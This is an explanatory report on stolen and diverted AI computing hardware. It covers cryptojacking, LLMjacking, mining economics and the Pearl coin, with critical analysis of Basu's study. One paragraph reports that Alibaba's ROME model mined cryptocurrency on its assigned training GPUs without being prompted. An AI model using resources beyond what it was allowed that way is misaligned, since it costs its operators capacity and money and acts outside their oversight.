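# Theft and misuse of AI computing hardware, including for cryptocurrency mining

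## AI chips, mining and the forms of diversion

The theft and misuse of AI computing hardware covers several offences in which one party uses expensive chips and another pays for them. Intruders run their own programs on other people's servers. Fraudsters rent machines with stolen or invented identities, employees and students use their employer's or university's machines for private purposes, and cargo thieves steal chips being transported by road. In at least one case, an AI model diverted hardware during its training. The motive is usually money, because time on the chips can readily be used to earn cryptocurrency from networks that pay for computation, or sold to people who want cheap AI computing.

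### Accelerators and GPU-hours

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of cores, each of which works quickly through a long and varied list of instructions. Much of the chip's area is used to avoid delays, by fetching data early or guessing which way the program will branch. An accelerator is built for massively parallel arithmetic. Its thousands of small arithmetic units carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once, but it performs badly when each step must wait for the last. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images, a task in which the colour of each pixel can be calculated independently.

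These chips suit AI because training and running a model consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each produces a million entries. By the schoolbook method, each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions, for a total of about two billion operations. Because no entry depends on any other, a GPU can work on many thousands at once, while a CPU core works on a few at a time.

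The market measures this capacity in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours make 24. Large AI companies and many universities own their machines, which takes capital. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on $60 GPUs, cites a quotation of $600,000 for a system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each hour on an owned machine also has a cost. To calculate it, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) subtracts the resale value from the purchase price, spreads the remainder over every hour of the machine's service life, and adds electricity. For the H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, the result was within a few cents of a rental marketplace's hourly price.

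Everyone else rents machines in data centres owned by the large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) or by newer specialist firms that offer little but GPUs. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) checked price lists in September 2026 and found that an H100 cost roughly $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialists and $7 to $11 from large clouds, though Amazon's rate was available only to customers renting a whole eight-GPU machine. Clouds also sell "spot" capacity, spare machines that they can take back at short notice, which *Spotlight* (2026) found at less than a third of the standard price.

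A rental marketplace lists only machines that other people own, takes the payment and passes the job along. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *ClusterMAX 2.0* that renters on Vast.ai, one of these marketplaces, learn little about the supplier beyond the country.

*Agora* (2025), which surveyed ten providers, describes a shift from flat hourly rental to billing by the second and, for running trained models, by the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Per-token billing lets a thief take AI computing without direct access to a GPU, by sending requests on another customer's account.

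### Proof of work

The idea behind mining predates cryptocurrency. In the early 1990s, Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* proposed requiring a computer to solve a moderately hard problem before it could use a shared resource such as email. The work would be negligible for someone sending one message but heavy for a spammer sending a million. *Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, used such puzzles to keep a public ledger of payments without a bank. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, and the winner must attach evidence of heavy computation. To alter an old block, a cheat would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the honest miners.

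As a simplified example of mining, suppose a function turns any text into a number from 0 to 999,999 that looks random, so that changing one letter of the text gives an unrelated result. The network's rules set a target of 1,000. A miner adds a spare number to the end of the new block and runs the function on the combined text. The miner wins if the output is below 1,000, and otherwise changes the spare number and tries again. The only way to win is to keep guessing, which takes 1,000 tries on average. Anyone can then check the winning answer by running the function once.

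Suppose this network has ten miners, each making ten guesses a second. Their combined hash rate, the number of guesses per second, is 100, and they find a block about every ten seconds. When ten more miners join at the same speed, blocks start arriving about every five seconds. The rules then cut the target to 500, so a block takes 2,000 guesses on average and the interval returns to about ten seconds. The reward for a block stays the same, but each of the original miners now wins one block in twenty instead of one in ten, while using the same amount of electricity.

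Bitcoin works this way. *Block Chain*, a chapter of its developer documentation, explains that the network resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that the next 2,016 should take two weeks, and that each reset can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. According to the post *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026), the network was making about 10²¹ guesses a second in February 2026. At one block every ten minutes, that is about 6 × 10²³ guesses per block, while checking the answer takes only as much work as one guess.

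Mining, like matrix multiplication, can run in parallel because guesses are independent of one another. But an AI chip isn't necessarily good at mining a given coin, because coins use different functions. Bitcoin miners long ago moved to chips that do nothing else. Miners of Pearl, a coin launched in April 2026, do matrix multiplication on Nvidia GPUs, as Philpot reported for the mining-data site Hashrate Index. Pearl's mining difficulty rose quickly. Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* described miners joining with rented cloud GPUs until the estimated daily revenue of one consumer card had fallen by 49%.

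A miner working alone with a millionth of Bitcoin's hash rate would wait 19 years, on average, to win a block. An intruder who held that much hardware for a week would have about one chance in a thousand of earning anything. Mining pools replace these rare large rewards with small, steady payments. A pool sets its members an easier target than the network's, and members send in every result that meets it. The developer documentation's chapter on *Mining* calls such a result a share, since it proves that the member has done part of the work. If the pool's target is 100 times easier, about 100 shares will come in for each one that also wins a block, so the pool can pay a hundredth of the reward per share. Pools can accept work from strangers because a member who finds the winning result can't keep the reward. The block already names the pool as payee, and any change to the block would invalidate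 the result.

Mining spares a thief most of the work of selling. Anyone who steals computing to rent it out needs customers, a working service and a way to collect payment, whereas a miner needs only a network connection and an address to receive coins. Under Nakamoto's rules the new coin belongs to whoever made the block, and miners "do not need to be identified". Nakamoto deliberately tied influence over the ledger to computing power rather than internet addresses, which a cheat could acquire in bulk. A system that weighs only computing power cannot tell whose computer did the work, so a guess from a hijacked server counts as much as any other. The thief still has to turn coins into cash, which is harder with an obscure coin; Tom's Hardware noted that Pearl changed hands only on minor exchanges with thin trading.

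Mining that would lose money for a paying customer can still attract someone using stolen computing time. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (2018) described how GPU owners could switch between mining and AI training according to which paid more at the moment. An honest owner has to make that comparison, and a renter has to earn more than the rent, but a thief pays for neither the hardware nor the power and so profits from any coins mined. The thief can instead resell the computing time, which the shortage of AI computing has made more attractive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rental capacity had sold out by the spring of 2026.

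### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the use or removal of computing hardware for a purpose its owner has not authorised. Anyone who honestly pays to rent a machine is treated as its owner for the rental period.

Waste falls outside the definition. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, gave AI agents research tasks on simulated GPUs and found that 52% of the GPU time went into work the answer needed, 22% went into unnecessary work, and the GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. This matters for detecting theft, because a GPU can be busy or unexpectedly idle for innocent reasons.

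Mining cryptocurrency on a machine that the miner has rented and paid for is not diversion. Some marketplaces explicitly allow mining: Clore's *FAQ* lists it alongside AI development as a use for its GPUs, and Vast.ai's *FAQ Hosting* page tells machine owners that they can run their own low-priority jobs, including mining, when no one is renting the hardware. The AWS service terms, as updated in May 2026, prohibit customers from mining on any AWS service. Other providers require permission. Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly bans crypto mining on its cloud services* reported that Microsoft requires prior written approval, and Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy requires written consent for mining on its GPU cloud.

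A customer who mines despite such a clause has broken a contract, which is different from theft. Thunder Compute, another GPU cloud, closes the customer's account, revokes any credit and bills for everything used. It can do that because there is a real customer to bill. When someone uses a false name or a stolen card, the provider has no such customer, and the same mining becomes diversion.

### Five routes

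The oldest form of diversion is intrusion, in which someone finds a server that is open to the internet and has a flaw or no password, and installs a program on it. If the program mines cryptocurrency, this is called cryptojacking. The intruder takes GPU time, or CPU time if the server has no GPU or the program cannot use one. The victim faces a higher electricity bill and slower work of its own or, if it rents the server, a cloud bill that may grow for weeks before anyone checks it.

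Thieves can gain access through accounts without exploiting a flaw in any server. A thief with a customer's password or access key can start new machines, so the loss is not limited to the hardware the victim already had running, and the bill goes first to the customer. If the thief opened the account under false details, the provider bears the loss. Free trials carry the same risk, and Google Cloud bars mining in its trial and limits trial users to eight processor cores at a time. Thieves can also use stolen keys to take tokens from a language model, a practice known as LLMjacking.

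Authorised users, such as administrators and students, can use their existing logins to take computing hours that an employer, a university or a research funder has paid for. Academic computing is especially exposed because its users often see no price. Boscoe and colleagues, for example, ran their system on an H100 whose use counted against a grant-funded allocation of "service units", and the research group paid no cash. The computer science department at New Mexico Tech forbids mining and all other blockchain activity on its machines.

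AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands and uses tools to complete a task, can also divert hardware. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, records that during training the model used some of its assigned GPUs for mining without being prompted to do so. The company lost training capacity and incurred higher costs. This route differs from the others because it may involve no human thief, and it is unclear how a legal concept such as intent would apply.

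Physical theft takes the chip and all the computing time it has left. A thief who knows where to sell a GPU can profit without knowing how to run one. The loss falls on whoever owns or insures the chips when they are stolen, which is often in transit. *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026) describes the hijacking of an $11.4 million Nvidia shipment in California.

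### Speed or neglect

Faster chips may attract more thieves because each stolen hour does more work, or thieves may simply take whatever is poorly guarded, some of which now contains GPUs. If speed is the attraction, owners should concentrate their protection on the fastest machines and expect the danger to grow with each generation of chips. If poor security is the cause, closing off exposed servers and protecting access keys will do more good, whatever the hardware.

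A list of victims with GPUs doesn't show that thieves were looking for GPUs, because an intruder who tries every open server on the internet will reach some GPU machines by chance. Stronger evidence would be thieves searching for AI software in particular, choosing GPU machines when a stolen account lets them start any kind, or installing mining programs that use the GPU and not just the CPU. Each of those choices takes some effort, and a thief who didn't care about speed would have no reason to make it. Cargo theft looks like the clearest case of thieves wanting the chips themselves, but even there the signs can be ambiguous. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a theft in which the Nvidia name on the truck may have been the whole attraction or may have been irrelevant.

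## Which cryptocurrencies AI chips can mine

Coins use different functions, so the best mining hardware depends on the network. On some networks it is the hardware that does the most simple operations per second, and on others it is the hardware with the fastest memory, or an ordinary processor that handles varied instructions well. An H100 is close to worthless on one network and among the fastest machines on another.

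### Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero

Bitcoin uses SHA-256, a function that scrambles a short message through a series of additions, bit shifts and logical operations. Because the series never varies and needs almost no memory, a manufacturer can build a chip that does only this calculation. A recent Bitcoin machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second on 3.5 kilowatts. A top gaming GPU makes around ten billion, and an H100 does no better, because most of its arithmetic power is in matrix units that SHA-256 cannot use.

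A GPU making ten billion guesses a second contributes about one part in a hundred billion of the Bitcoin network's total. The network issues roughly 450 new bitcoins a day, worth about $34 million at early November 2026 prices, so the GPU would earn about three hundredths of a cent a day. Even someone who pays for neither the chip nor the electricity has no reason to mine Bitcoin on it.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, could be mined competitively with GPUs until 2022. Its designers wanted to prevent specialised chips from gaining the advantage they had in Bitcoin mining, so they made mining speed depend on how fast a chip could read memory. Each guess in Ethash, Ethereum's mining function, required reading 64 pieces of data of 128 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total, from unpredictable places in a table that had grown to about five gigabytes by 2022. The RTX 3090, a gaming GPU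 from 2020, can read 936 billion bytes a second, enough for about 114 million guesses a second, which is close to what miners got from it in practice. Adding arithmetic units would not have increased that rate. Specialised Ethash machines also needed fast memory, and their advantage over GPUs was only a few-fold, compared with thousands-fold for Bitcoin machines.

Data-centre chips could mine Ethereum, but they were poor value for anyone who had to buy them. Nvidia's A100 had about 1.7 times the memory speed of the RTX 3090 but cost several times as much. Miners bought so many gaming cards that Nvidia limited how fast some models could mine Ethereum. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched from mining to proof of stake, in which participants lock up coins to earn the right to add blocks. Miners moved their GPUs to smaller coins, which together paid far less, and most of those who paid for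 their own electricity could no longer cover its cost.

Monero, a coin whose ledger hides who paid whom, is better suited to mining on ordinary processors (CPUs) than on GPUs. Since November 2019 it has used RandomX, which requires the miner to run a chain of eight randomly generated programs in order for each guess. The programs mix whole-number and fractional arithmetic, branch depending on earlier results, and keep their working data in two megabytes of memory, which fits in a CPU's fast cache. GPUs lose their efficiency when the programs change with every guess, and a good desktop CPU outperforms a much more expensive GPU at RandomX.

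An AI server can still mine Monero on its CPUs, which are often large and have plenty of cache. But an intruder who installs XMRig, a widely used mining program that runs mostly on CPUs, gets little or nothing from the accelerators, which account for most of the server's price. For more than three years after Ethereum's switch to proof of stake, no large coin made good use of an AI chip's matrix units.

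### Making the work useful

Pearl, the coin that changed this, came out of an older complaint that the computation done for proof of work has no other use. Dwork and Naor already regretted this in their paper on junk mail. Having each miner do a useful job before making the usual guesses would not solve the problem, because a cheat could skip the job and make only the guesses. The reward has to depend on the useful calculation itself, and mining must add hardly any work to it.

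Making proof of work useful proved difficult. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a scheme published in 2017 in which a miner had to solve many versions of a problem to prove the solution of one. According to the paper, the group behind the scheme withdrew its claims of usefulness the next year. The paper also quotes Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, who judged in 2019 that useful proof of work was "probably not feasible", and attributes Ethereum's switch away from proof of work largely to that belief. This probably overstates the belief's influence, since Ethereum's developers had planned to leave proof of work from the start.

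Weinstein went on to co-found Pearl Research Labs, which turned the paper's method into a working coin. Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, dates the launch to 27 April 2026. Pearl's developers adapted existing Bitcoin software, with blocks about two minutes apart, a reward that declines over time and a cap of 2.1 billion coins, a hundred times Bitcoin's. The main change was to the work, which in Pearl goes as follows:

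1. The miner chooses two matrices, A and B, filled with whole numbers from −64 to 64, and commits to them by hashing them, that is, by computing a short fingerprint that would change if any entry changed.
2. The miner uses the fingerprint, together with a fresh seed that nobody could have known in advance, to generate two matrices of random-looking noise, E and F.
3. The miner adds the noise and multiplies (A + E) by (B + F), working in small square blocks called tiles. Each tile of the answer starts at zero and grows as the miner adds one partial product after another.
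4. The miner condenses the running totals for each tile into a short value and hashes it.
5. If the hash is below the network's target, the miner has won a block. If not, the miner goes on to the next tile.
6. The winner publishes a proof containing the parts of the matrices that went into the winning tile, with evidence that they match the original commitment. Others recompute that tile and check the hash.

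A miner who wants the true product of A and B must then subtract the noise. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, if A is 3, B is 5, E is 2 and F is 4, the noisy product is (A + E) × (B + F) = 5 × 9 = 45. The noise added A × F + E × (B + F) = 12 + 18 = 30, and subtracting it leaves 15, the product of A and B.

If E and F were completely random, this correction would take two further full matrix multiplications. An honest miner would then do three, while a cheat with no use for the answer would do one. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build each noise matrix by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one, so that the miner can multiply by these thin pieces instead of the full noise matrix. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns and pieces 10 wide, the main product needs a billion multiplications of individual numbers. Making and removing the noise takes six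 thin products of ten million each, an overhead of 6%. With 10,000 rows and columns and pieces of the same width, the overhead falls to 0.6%.

The miner hashes running totals and not just the final answer because thin noise would otherwise allow a shortcut. A cheat could choose matrices full of zeros. The noisy product would then be E × F, which the thin pieces make quick to calculate. This shortcut gives the final answer but not the running totals for every tile, and the paper's conjecture is that nobody can get those much faster than by doing the whole multiplication. If that is right, zeros take as much work as any other input. The conjecture is less secure than the assumption behind the version with fully random noise, where cheating would require a faster way to multiply random matrices in general.

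### Why random numbers earn the same reward

Every tile has the same chance of winning whatever the matrices contain. This stops miners from cheating with zeros, but it also means the reward doesn't depend on whether the computation is useful. A miner who multiplies a language model's weights by a customer's prompt gains no advantage over one who multiplies random numbers. Random numbers are also easier to supply, because the miner needs no model, no customers and no step to remove the noise.

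Pearl's checking software confirms that the matrix entries lie between −64 and 64, that the published pieces match the commitment, that the winning tile is correct and that its hash meets the target. It cannot check where the matrices came from. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) made 20 proofs from random matrices at reduced difficulty, and all 20 passed. Pearl's own reference mining code fills its matrices with random numbers.

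A statistical filter would not solve this for long. Trained models have mostly small weights and a few large ones, whereas the usual random matrices contain every value equally often. Basu measured the difference with kurtosis, a statistic that rises as extreme values become more common. Evenly spread numbers scored 1.79 and simulated model weights scored 3.33. But numbers drawn from a bell curve scored 2.97, and a miner could use those with practically no extra work. A stricter test might still separate them from model weights, but it could also reject some genuine models.

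Even proof that the weights came from a real model would not show that the work was useful, because a miner could feed the model meaningless prompts. Komargodski and colleagues define a useful task as one that somebody will pay for, but a matrix doesn't show whether anybody paid. Basu discusses contracts on the ledger under which paying customers would supply the matrices, an idea that Pearl lists as future work. A miner could still pose as a customer and pay itself, so the rules would also have to make that unprofitable.

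### What Basu found on the network

To find out what hardware Pearl's miners were using, Basu collected data on 8,012 machines, or "workers", on 30 and 31 May 2026. The data came from the public records of AlphaPool, a mining pool with about 21% of the network's hash rate. The records gave each worker's speed but not its hardware, so Basu inferred its GPU type from its speed. About 78% of workers fell into three bands of consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 up to the RTX 4080. Only 289 workers, or 3.6%, were fast enough to count as H100s or better.

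These proportions are rough. The A100, a data-centre chip, shares a speed band with the consumer RTX 3090, so some of the "consumer" machines may have been in data centres. Several cheap cards reporting as a single worker would also look like one expensive card. The workers all belonged to the pool's 15 largest miners and, based on the midpoint of each speed band, supplied only about a twentieth of the whole network's hash rate. The sample excluded the official Pearl pool, which according to Philpot accepted only H100s and H200s and charged a 20% fee, so data-centre chips were probably more common across the network than in AlphaPool. Data-centre chips also did a disproportionate share of the mining. By the same midpoints, the 3.6% of workers in the top bands did roughly 15% of the sample's mining.

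Basu's evidence suggests that most of the miners were not running AI models, although Philpot and Tom's Hardware had described them as running models that nobody had asked for. Basu searched the text embedded in alpha-miner, the program that AlphaPool's miners generally used, and found 4,803 pieces of text connected with mining or matrix multiplication and none connected with language models. Basu acknowledges that a developer can remove such text, but the program's low memory use also suggested that it had loaded no model.

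Basu goes further and concludes that the entire network produced "zero useful AI computation". That is too strong for evidence about one program and one pool, especially since at least one company says it mines Pearl while serving customers. Basu's estimate of the network's size, 320,000 RTX 3090s drawing 112 megawatts, may also be too high. Basu divides the total hash rate by an assumed 75 trillion operations per second per card and allows 350 watts for each, but 75 trillion is the bottom of Basu's own range for the RTX 3090, which extends to 120 trillion. The middle of that range would give about 250,000 cards, and since newer chips do more work per watt, the true power draw may have been lower still.

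Basu also tested which hardware can mine Pearl, using a program that earned 41 accepted shares on an AMD MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, and three on an Nvidia RTX 3090. Philpot and Tom's Hardware had both described mining as limited to Nvidia chips. The AMD chip was 3.7 times as fast as the RTX 3090. An eight-core server CPU was about 2,200 times slower than the RTX 3090, although a skilled programmer could speed up the simple program used on the CPU. With RandomX, CPUs are faster than GPUs.

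Mining Pearl needs little of the memory, storage and networking that help make AI clusters expensive, according to Mike San Miguel, who sells GPUs for the mining company Luxor. He said on a podcast quoted by Philpot that the coin therefore suits GPUs without the fast connections needed for large-scale training. Philpot also works for Luxor, which has a commercial interest in demand for such machines.

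### Break-even prices

To estimate whether an honest renter could profit, Basu divided each card's hourly rent by the number of coins it should mine in an hour. This gives the coin price at which mining covers the rent. Basu used rents near the bottom of the market, which make mining look more profitable. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the median rents Basu recorded on Vast.ai at the end of May. For the RTX 3060 Ti, it uses the median for budget cards as a group.

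| Card | Rent assumed, per hour | Coins per hour | Break-even coin price | Break-even at median rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $0.10 | 0.22 | $0.46 | $0.82 |
| RTX 3090 | $0.20 | 0.26 | $0.77 | $1.31 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.55 | 0.88 | $0.63 | $1.07 |
| H100 | $1.50 | 2.15 | $0.70 | $1.94 |

Basu used an early June coin price of $0.76. At that price, every card except the RTX 3090 made a profit at the lower rents, but all four lost money at the median rents. The H100 mined about eight times as many coins per hour as the RTX 3090 but cost about eight times as much to rent, so a miner paying rent had little reason to prefer it. A thief, who pays no rent, would gain about eight times as much per hour from an H100 as from an RTX 3090.

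Basu's own mining yielded much less than the table predicts. Several rented RTX 3090s earned 1.2477 coins in about eight hours for $5.70 in rent, or $4.57 a coin. At the rents Basu quotes, $0.17 to $0.28 an hour, $5.70 buys 20 to 34 GPU-hours, so each GPU earned 0.04 to 0.06 coins an hour, against 0.26 in the table. The MI300X did even worse, earning a hundredth of a coin in 22 minutes. Basu does not explain the gap. Short sessions may explain part of it, because the pool bases payments on a window of recent shares and a new miner has few in it. The table's yields agree with the number of coins the network was issuing per unit of hash rate, so they may be right as long-run averages.

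The study also uses two prices for the same coin. The table assumes $0.76, but Basu reports a net loss of $5.44 on the $5.70 session, which values the coins at about $0.21 each. At $0.76, the loss would have been $4.75. Basu also uses the lower price when asking why miners continue at a 72% loss, but elsewhere describes the same card as almost breaking even. Philpot warns that the leading price sites list a different coin under Pearl's abbreviation, PRL, which may explain the $0.21 price.

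### The effect on GPU rents

Pearl affected people who weren't mining, because miners and researchers rent the same cards. Basu calculated from Vast.ai's price history that rents for budget GPUs rose by an average of 38%, while the share of these machines in use rose from 57% to 94%. Basu estimates that the monthly bill for a researcher using 100 hours rose from $15 to $21. One miner said in a video that he had stopped renting out five RTX 5090s for AI and was using them to mine Pearl instead.

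Rents might have risen anyway, since demand for AI computing was growing. To separate the two causes, Basu used data-centre GPUs as a comparison group, reasoning that their higher rents made them less attractive to miners. Their rents rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points of the 38% rise to Pearl.

The subtraction is valid only if rents in both groups would have changed equally without Pearl. Budget rents had been flat for six months, which partly supports this assumption, but the groups serve different customers, and a shortage of AI computing might not affect them equally. Miners also used H100s, so Pearl may have raised rents in the comparison group too, which would make 23 points an underestimate.

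The timing supports Basu's account, but less clearly than Basu suggests. The RTX 3090's median rent had been stable for months, then rose from $0.145 to $0.276 in the two weeks after alpha-miner's public release on 15 May. A rush of miners seems the best explanation for such a sudden jump. Basu also credits Pearl with a slower rise in use, from 57% to 77%, after a launch in March. If Philpot's launch date of 27 April is correct, any earlier part of that rise had another cause.

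Basu estimates the added cost to renters on Vast.ai at $600,000 a year by applying the 23% increase to about 2,000 budget machines at $0.15 an hour. This assumes that the increase lasts all year and that the machines are always rented. Most of this sum is a transfer to the machines' owners, who collect the higher rents, though Basu calls it a deadweight loss, the economists' term for value that nobody receives. The actual losses are the electricity used for mining and the research that people could no longer afford to run.

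### The companies' case

Neither Pearl Research Labs nor Together AI, an AI cloud company that works with Pearl, appears to have responded publicly to Basu's study. Their position is clear from a joint announcement made about a month before the study. Together AI (2026) introduced a version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, at a discount of more than 25%. It expected to recover the discount from the future value of the coins. In the same announcement, Weinstein, Pearl's chief executive, said the technology lets GPUs produce coins while they do AI work, "at no additional cost". Basu attributes that statement to Together AI.

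Basu calls the discounted service "financial arbitrage", arguing that Together AI runs the model on its own GPUs, separately from the mining network, and uses income from the coins to lower the price. Weinstein instead describes the coins as a by-product of the same computation used to answer customers, which the protocol was designed to allow. If he is right, this part of the network does useful work, but it could be a tiny share of the network because the announcement does not say how many GPUs are involved.

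The claim of "no additional cost" is also optimistic. The overhead of the paper's method becomes negligible only as matrices grow, and Basu estimates that a miner who also served a model would lose 10% to 30% of their hash rate. A company with paying customers might accept that loss because the coins are extra income, but someone mining on rented cards with no customers would lose coins and gain nothing from serving a model. Philpot, who thinks the method is sound, expects the outcome to depend on whether paid AI work grows faster than speculative mining.

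### Pearl in late 2026

Pearl later rose above its spring peak of about $1.65, although the rush of May had looked short-lived at the time. On 23 October 2026 it traded at $2.05, after a record high of $2.46, according to InsideBitcoins' *Pearl Price, Chart & Market Cap*. The coins in circulation were worth $729 million, which made Pearl the 89th-largest cryptocurrency. It traded at $1.79 on 7 November and $1.71 the following evening, according to EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026).

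The latest detailed count of Pearl's hardware seems to be Basu's from the end of May, but the number of coins gives some idea of how much hardware the network could support later. InsideBitcoins lists 355 million coins in circulation on 23 October, an average of just under two million a day since the April launch. The reward per block declines, so the daily figure was probably a little lower by then. At October and early November prices, miners together would have been earning more than $3 million a day, around twice the $1.63 million that Basu calculated for late spring. If rents had stayed the same, that income could have paid for about twice as many GPUs.

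It is unclear whether rents stayed the same. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Both are well above the $1.50 in Basu's break-even calculation, but below the median of $4.18 that Basu found among ten H100 offers in May. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 that still mined 2.15 coins an hour would have broken even at $1.27 a coin. The coin's price was well above that, so more miners would have had reason to join.

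Pearl coins were still harder to sell than to mine. Trading on 23 October came to $8.78 million, or 1.2% of Pearl's total value, compared with a median of 4.1% for the 100 largest coins. If miners had sold everything they earned that day, their sales would have been more than a third of all trading.

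## What a stolen GPU-hour earns the thief and costs the owner

A miner's expected income is the product of three numbers:

income per hour = (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per hour × price per coin

Basu puts the Pearl network's hash rate at 24 million terahashes per second (TH/s) at the end of May 2026. The network was adding 800 blocks a day with 2,674 coins in each, or about 89,000 coins an hour. An H100 runs at 500 to 700 TH/s. At 579 TH/s, it would supply about one part in 41,000 of the network's hash rate and receive 2.15 coins an hour, the yield in Basu's table. At $0.76 a coin, that is $1.63 an hour.

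Basu never mined on an H100, so this is only a calculation, and the result changes as the network does. Based on figures for 3 June from Kryptex, a mining pool, the same card would earn 1.52 coins an hour, or $1.16. The result differs mainly because blocks were arriving every 136 seconds instead of every 108.

An honest miner pays for rent or electricity out of this income, while a thief deducts only the cost of gaining access, most of which comes before any coins are mined, and some allowance for the risk of arrest. The thief therefore has reason to keep mining even when coin prices are too low for any paying miner to continue.

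Competition between mining gangs creates expenses for them, though these don't rise with the rental price of the machines they hijack. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the gangs fight one another for control of hijacked cloud machines, and some have developed advanced skills and infrastructure to do so. BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* overlooks this when it says that attackers have "little to no expenses".

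### Eight H100s for three days

An intruder who mined Pearl on a server with eight H100s for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours, would gross about $940 at Basu's yield and price. The owner would lose computing time worth about $2,400, or $2.56 for each dollar the thief earned, at the median H100 rent of $4.18 an hour that Basu recorded on Vast.ai in May.

By mid-November, MiningBoard's *PearlHash*, a page that tracks mining returns, showed a coin price of $1.54, twice the price in Basu's table. But the network's hash rate had grown to 83.66 million TH/s, and a block of 2,175 coins was arriving only every 194 seconds. At 579 TH/s, an H100 would have mined about 0.28 coins an hour, worth $0.43. MiningBoard's own estimate for the H100 is close, at about $0.44 an hour before electricity, or $8.77 a day after it. All the miners together were earning about $1.5 million a day, half of what they would have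 earned if coins were still being issued at the average rate since April.

The table applies these figures to the same theft. The autumn rows combine mid-November mining income with the two mid-October rents from EconoTimes.

| Prices used | Mining income per GPU-hour | Rent per GPU-hour | Thief's gross | Owner's loss | Loss per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, lowest rent | $1.63 | $1.47 | $941 | $847 | $0.90 |
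| May, median rent | $1.63 | $4.18 | $941 | $2,408 | $2.56 |
| Autumn, completed rentals | $0.43 | $2.74 | $248 | $1,578 | $6.37 |
| Autumn, advertised rentals | $0.43 | $3.53 | $248 | $2,033 | $8.21 |

The last column is the rent divided by the mining income. When it falls below $1, as in the first row, anyone who can rent at that price can mine honestly at a profit. New miners then join and reduce everyone's share, which pushes the figure back up.

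The thief may earn much less than the amount in the table. Basu's rented RTX 3090s mined only 15% to 23% of the coins predicted in the study's own table. If an H100 fell short by the same proportion, the thief in May would have grossed $145 to $217, and the owner would have lost $11 to $17 for each dollar mined.

Suppose that breaking in takes $100 worth of time and tools, and that the thief counts the risk of arrest as another $100. (Both numbers are invented.) After these costs, a thief mining on eight GPUs for three days would have made $741 in May but only $48 in mid-November. An honest renter would have lost $1,467 at the May median rental price and $1,330 at the autumn price for completed rentals. So a thief can profit when a renter can't, but by November mining alone was hardly worth a break-in of this size.

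### Where Sysdig's $53 comes from

The best-known estimate of this kind is much higher. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* concluded that victims of TeamTNT, a cryptojacking group, paid $53 for every dollar the group made. The security company traced more than $8,100 in cryptocurrency to the group and put the victims' cloud bills at more than $430,000.

The larger number is an estimate, not a figure from anyone's bill. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, explains that Sysdig found payments of about 40 Monero coins in ten wallets, then mined Monero on various rented Amazon machines at a median cost of about $11,000 a coin. Multiplying these two figures gives roughly the larger number. The ratio of 53 is therefore the cost of mining one coin on Amazon divided by the coin's price in April 2022, which implies a price of about $207.

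Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that TeamTNT may have had other wallets. Those would raise both the group's earnings and its victims' losses but leave the ratio between them unchanged, because Sysdig calculated the victims' bill from the coins mined. A change in the coin's price would alter the ratio, as Lang acknowledges. Sysdig also assumed that every victim was an Amazon customer paying by the hour. TeamTNT reportedly broke into more than 10,000 machines, taking whatever it found exposed, so some victims probably owned their machines and lost less than the estimate implies.

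The difference between $53 and $2.56 comes mostly from how well the chip suits the coin. Lang explains that most cloud servers had no GPU, so thieves chose the most valuable private coin they could mine on ordinary processors. Monero is designed for these processors, but the hourly price of a cloud machine also covers networking, support and the provider's profit, none of which helps a miner. Other thieves, and miners using desktop computers they already own, don't pay for any of this. Their competition keeps the income from mining Monero far below what Amazon charges for the computing time.

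A thief mining Pearl on an H100 uses the chip's matrix units, which are the main reason its rent is high. In May, the thief was competing with miners who rented their GPUs, and Basu estimated that the whole network's revenue was only 6% above its costs. By November, nobody paying a normal H100 rent could have made money mining Pearl, so the remaining miners must mostly have been people with cheaper access to GPUs, such as owners who pay only for electricity. The victim therefore lost more for each dollar the thief mined than in May.

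A thief who mines a badly chosen coin earns almost nothing. A GPU earns about 0.03 cents a day from Bitcoin, while an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour costs $66 a day. A thief mining Bitcoin on that H100 would cost the owner roughly $200,000 for each dollar earned.

TeamTNT's known earnings come to about 80 cents for each machine it reportedly broke into, though undiscovered wallets would raise the figure. One H100 mining Pearl for three days would have earned $31, even at November's low rate. A thief who finds a GPU server, even by luck, can therefore earn far more from it than TeamTNT did from a typical victim.

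### What the owner actually loses
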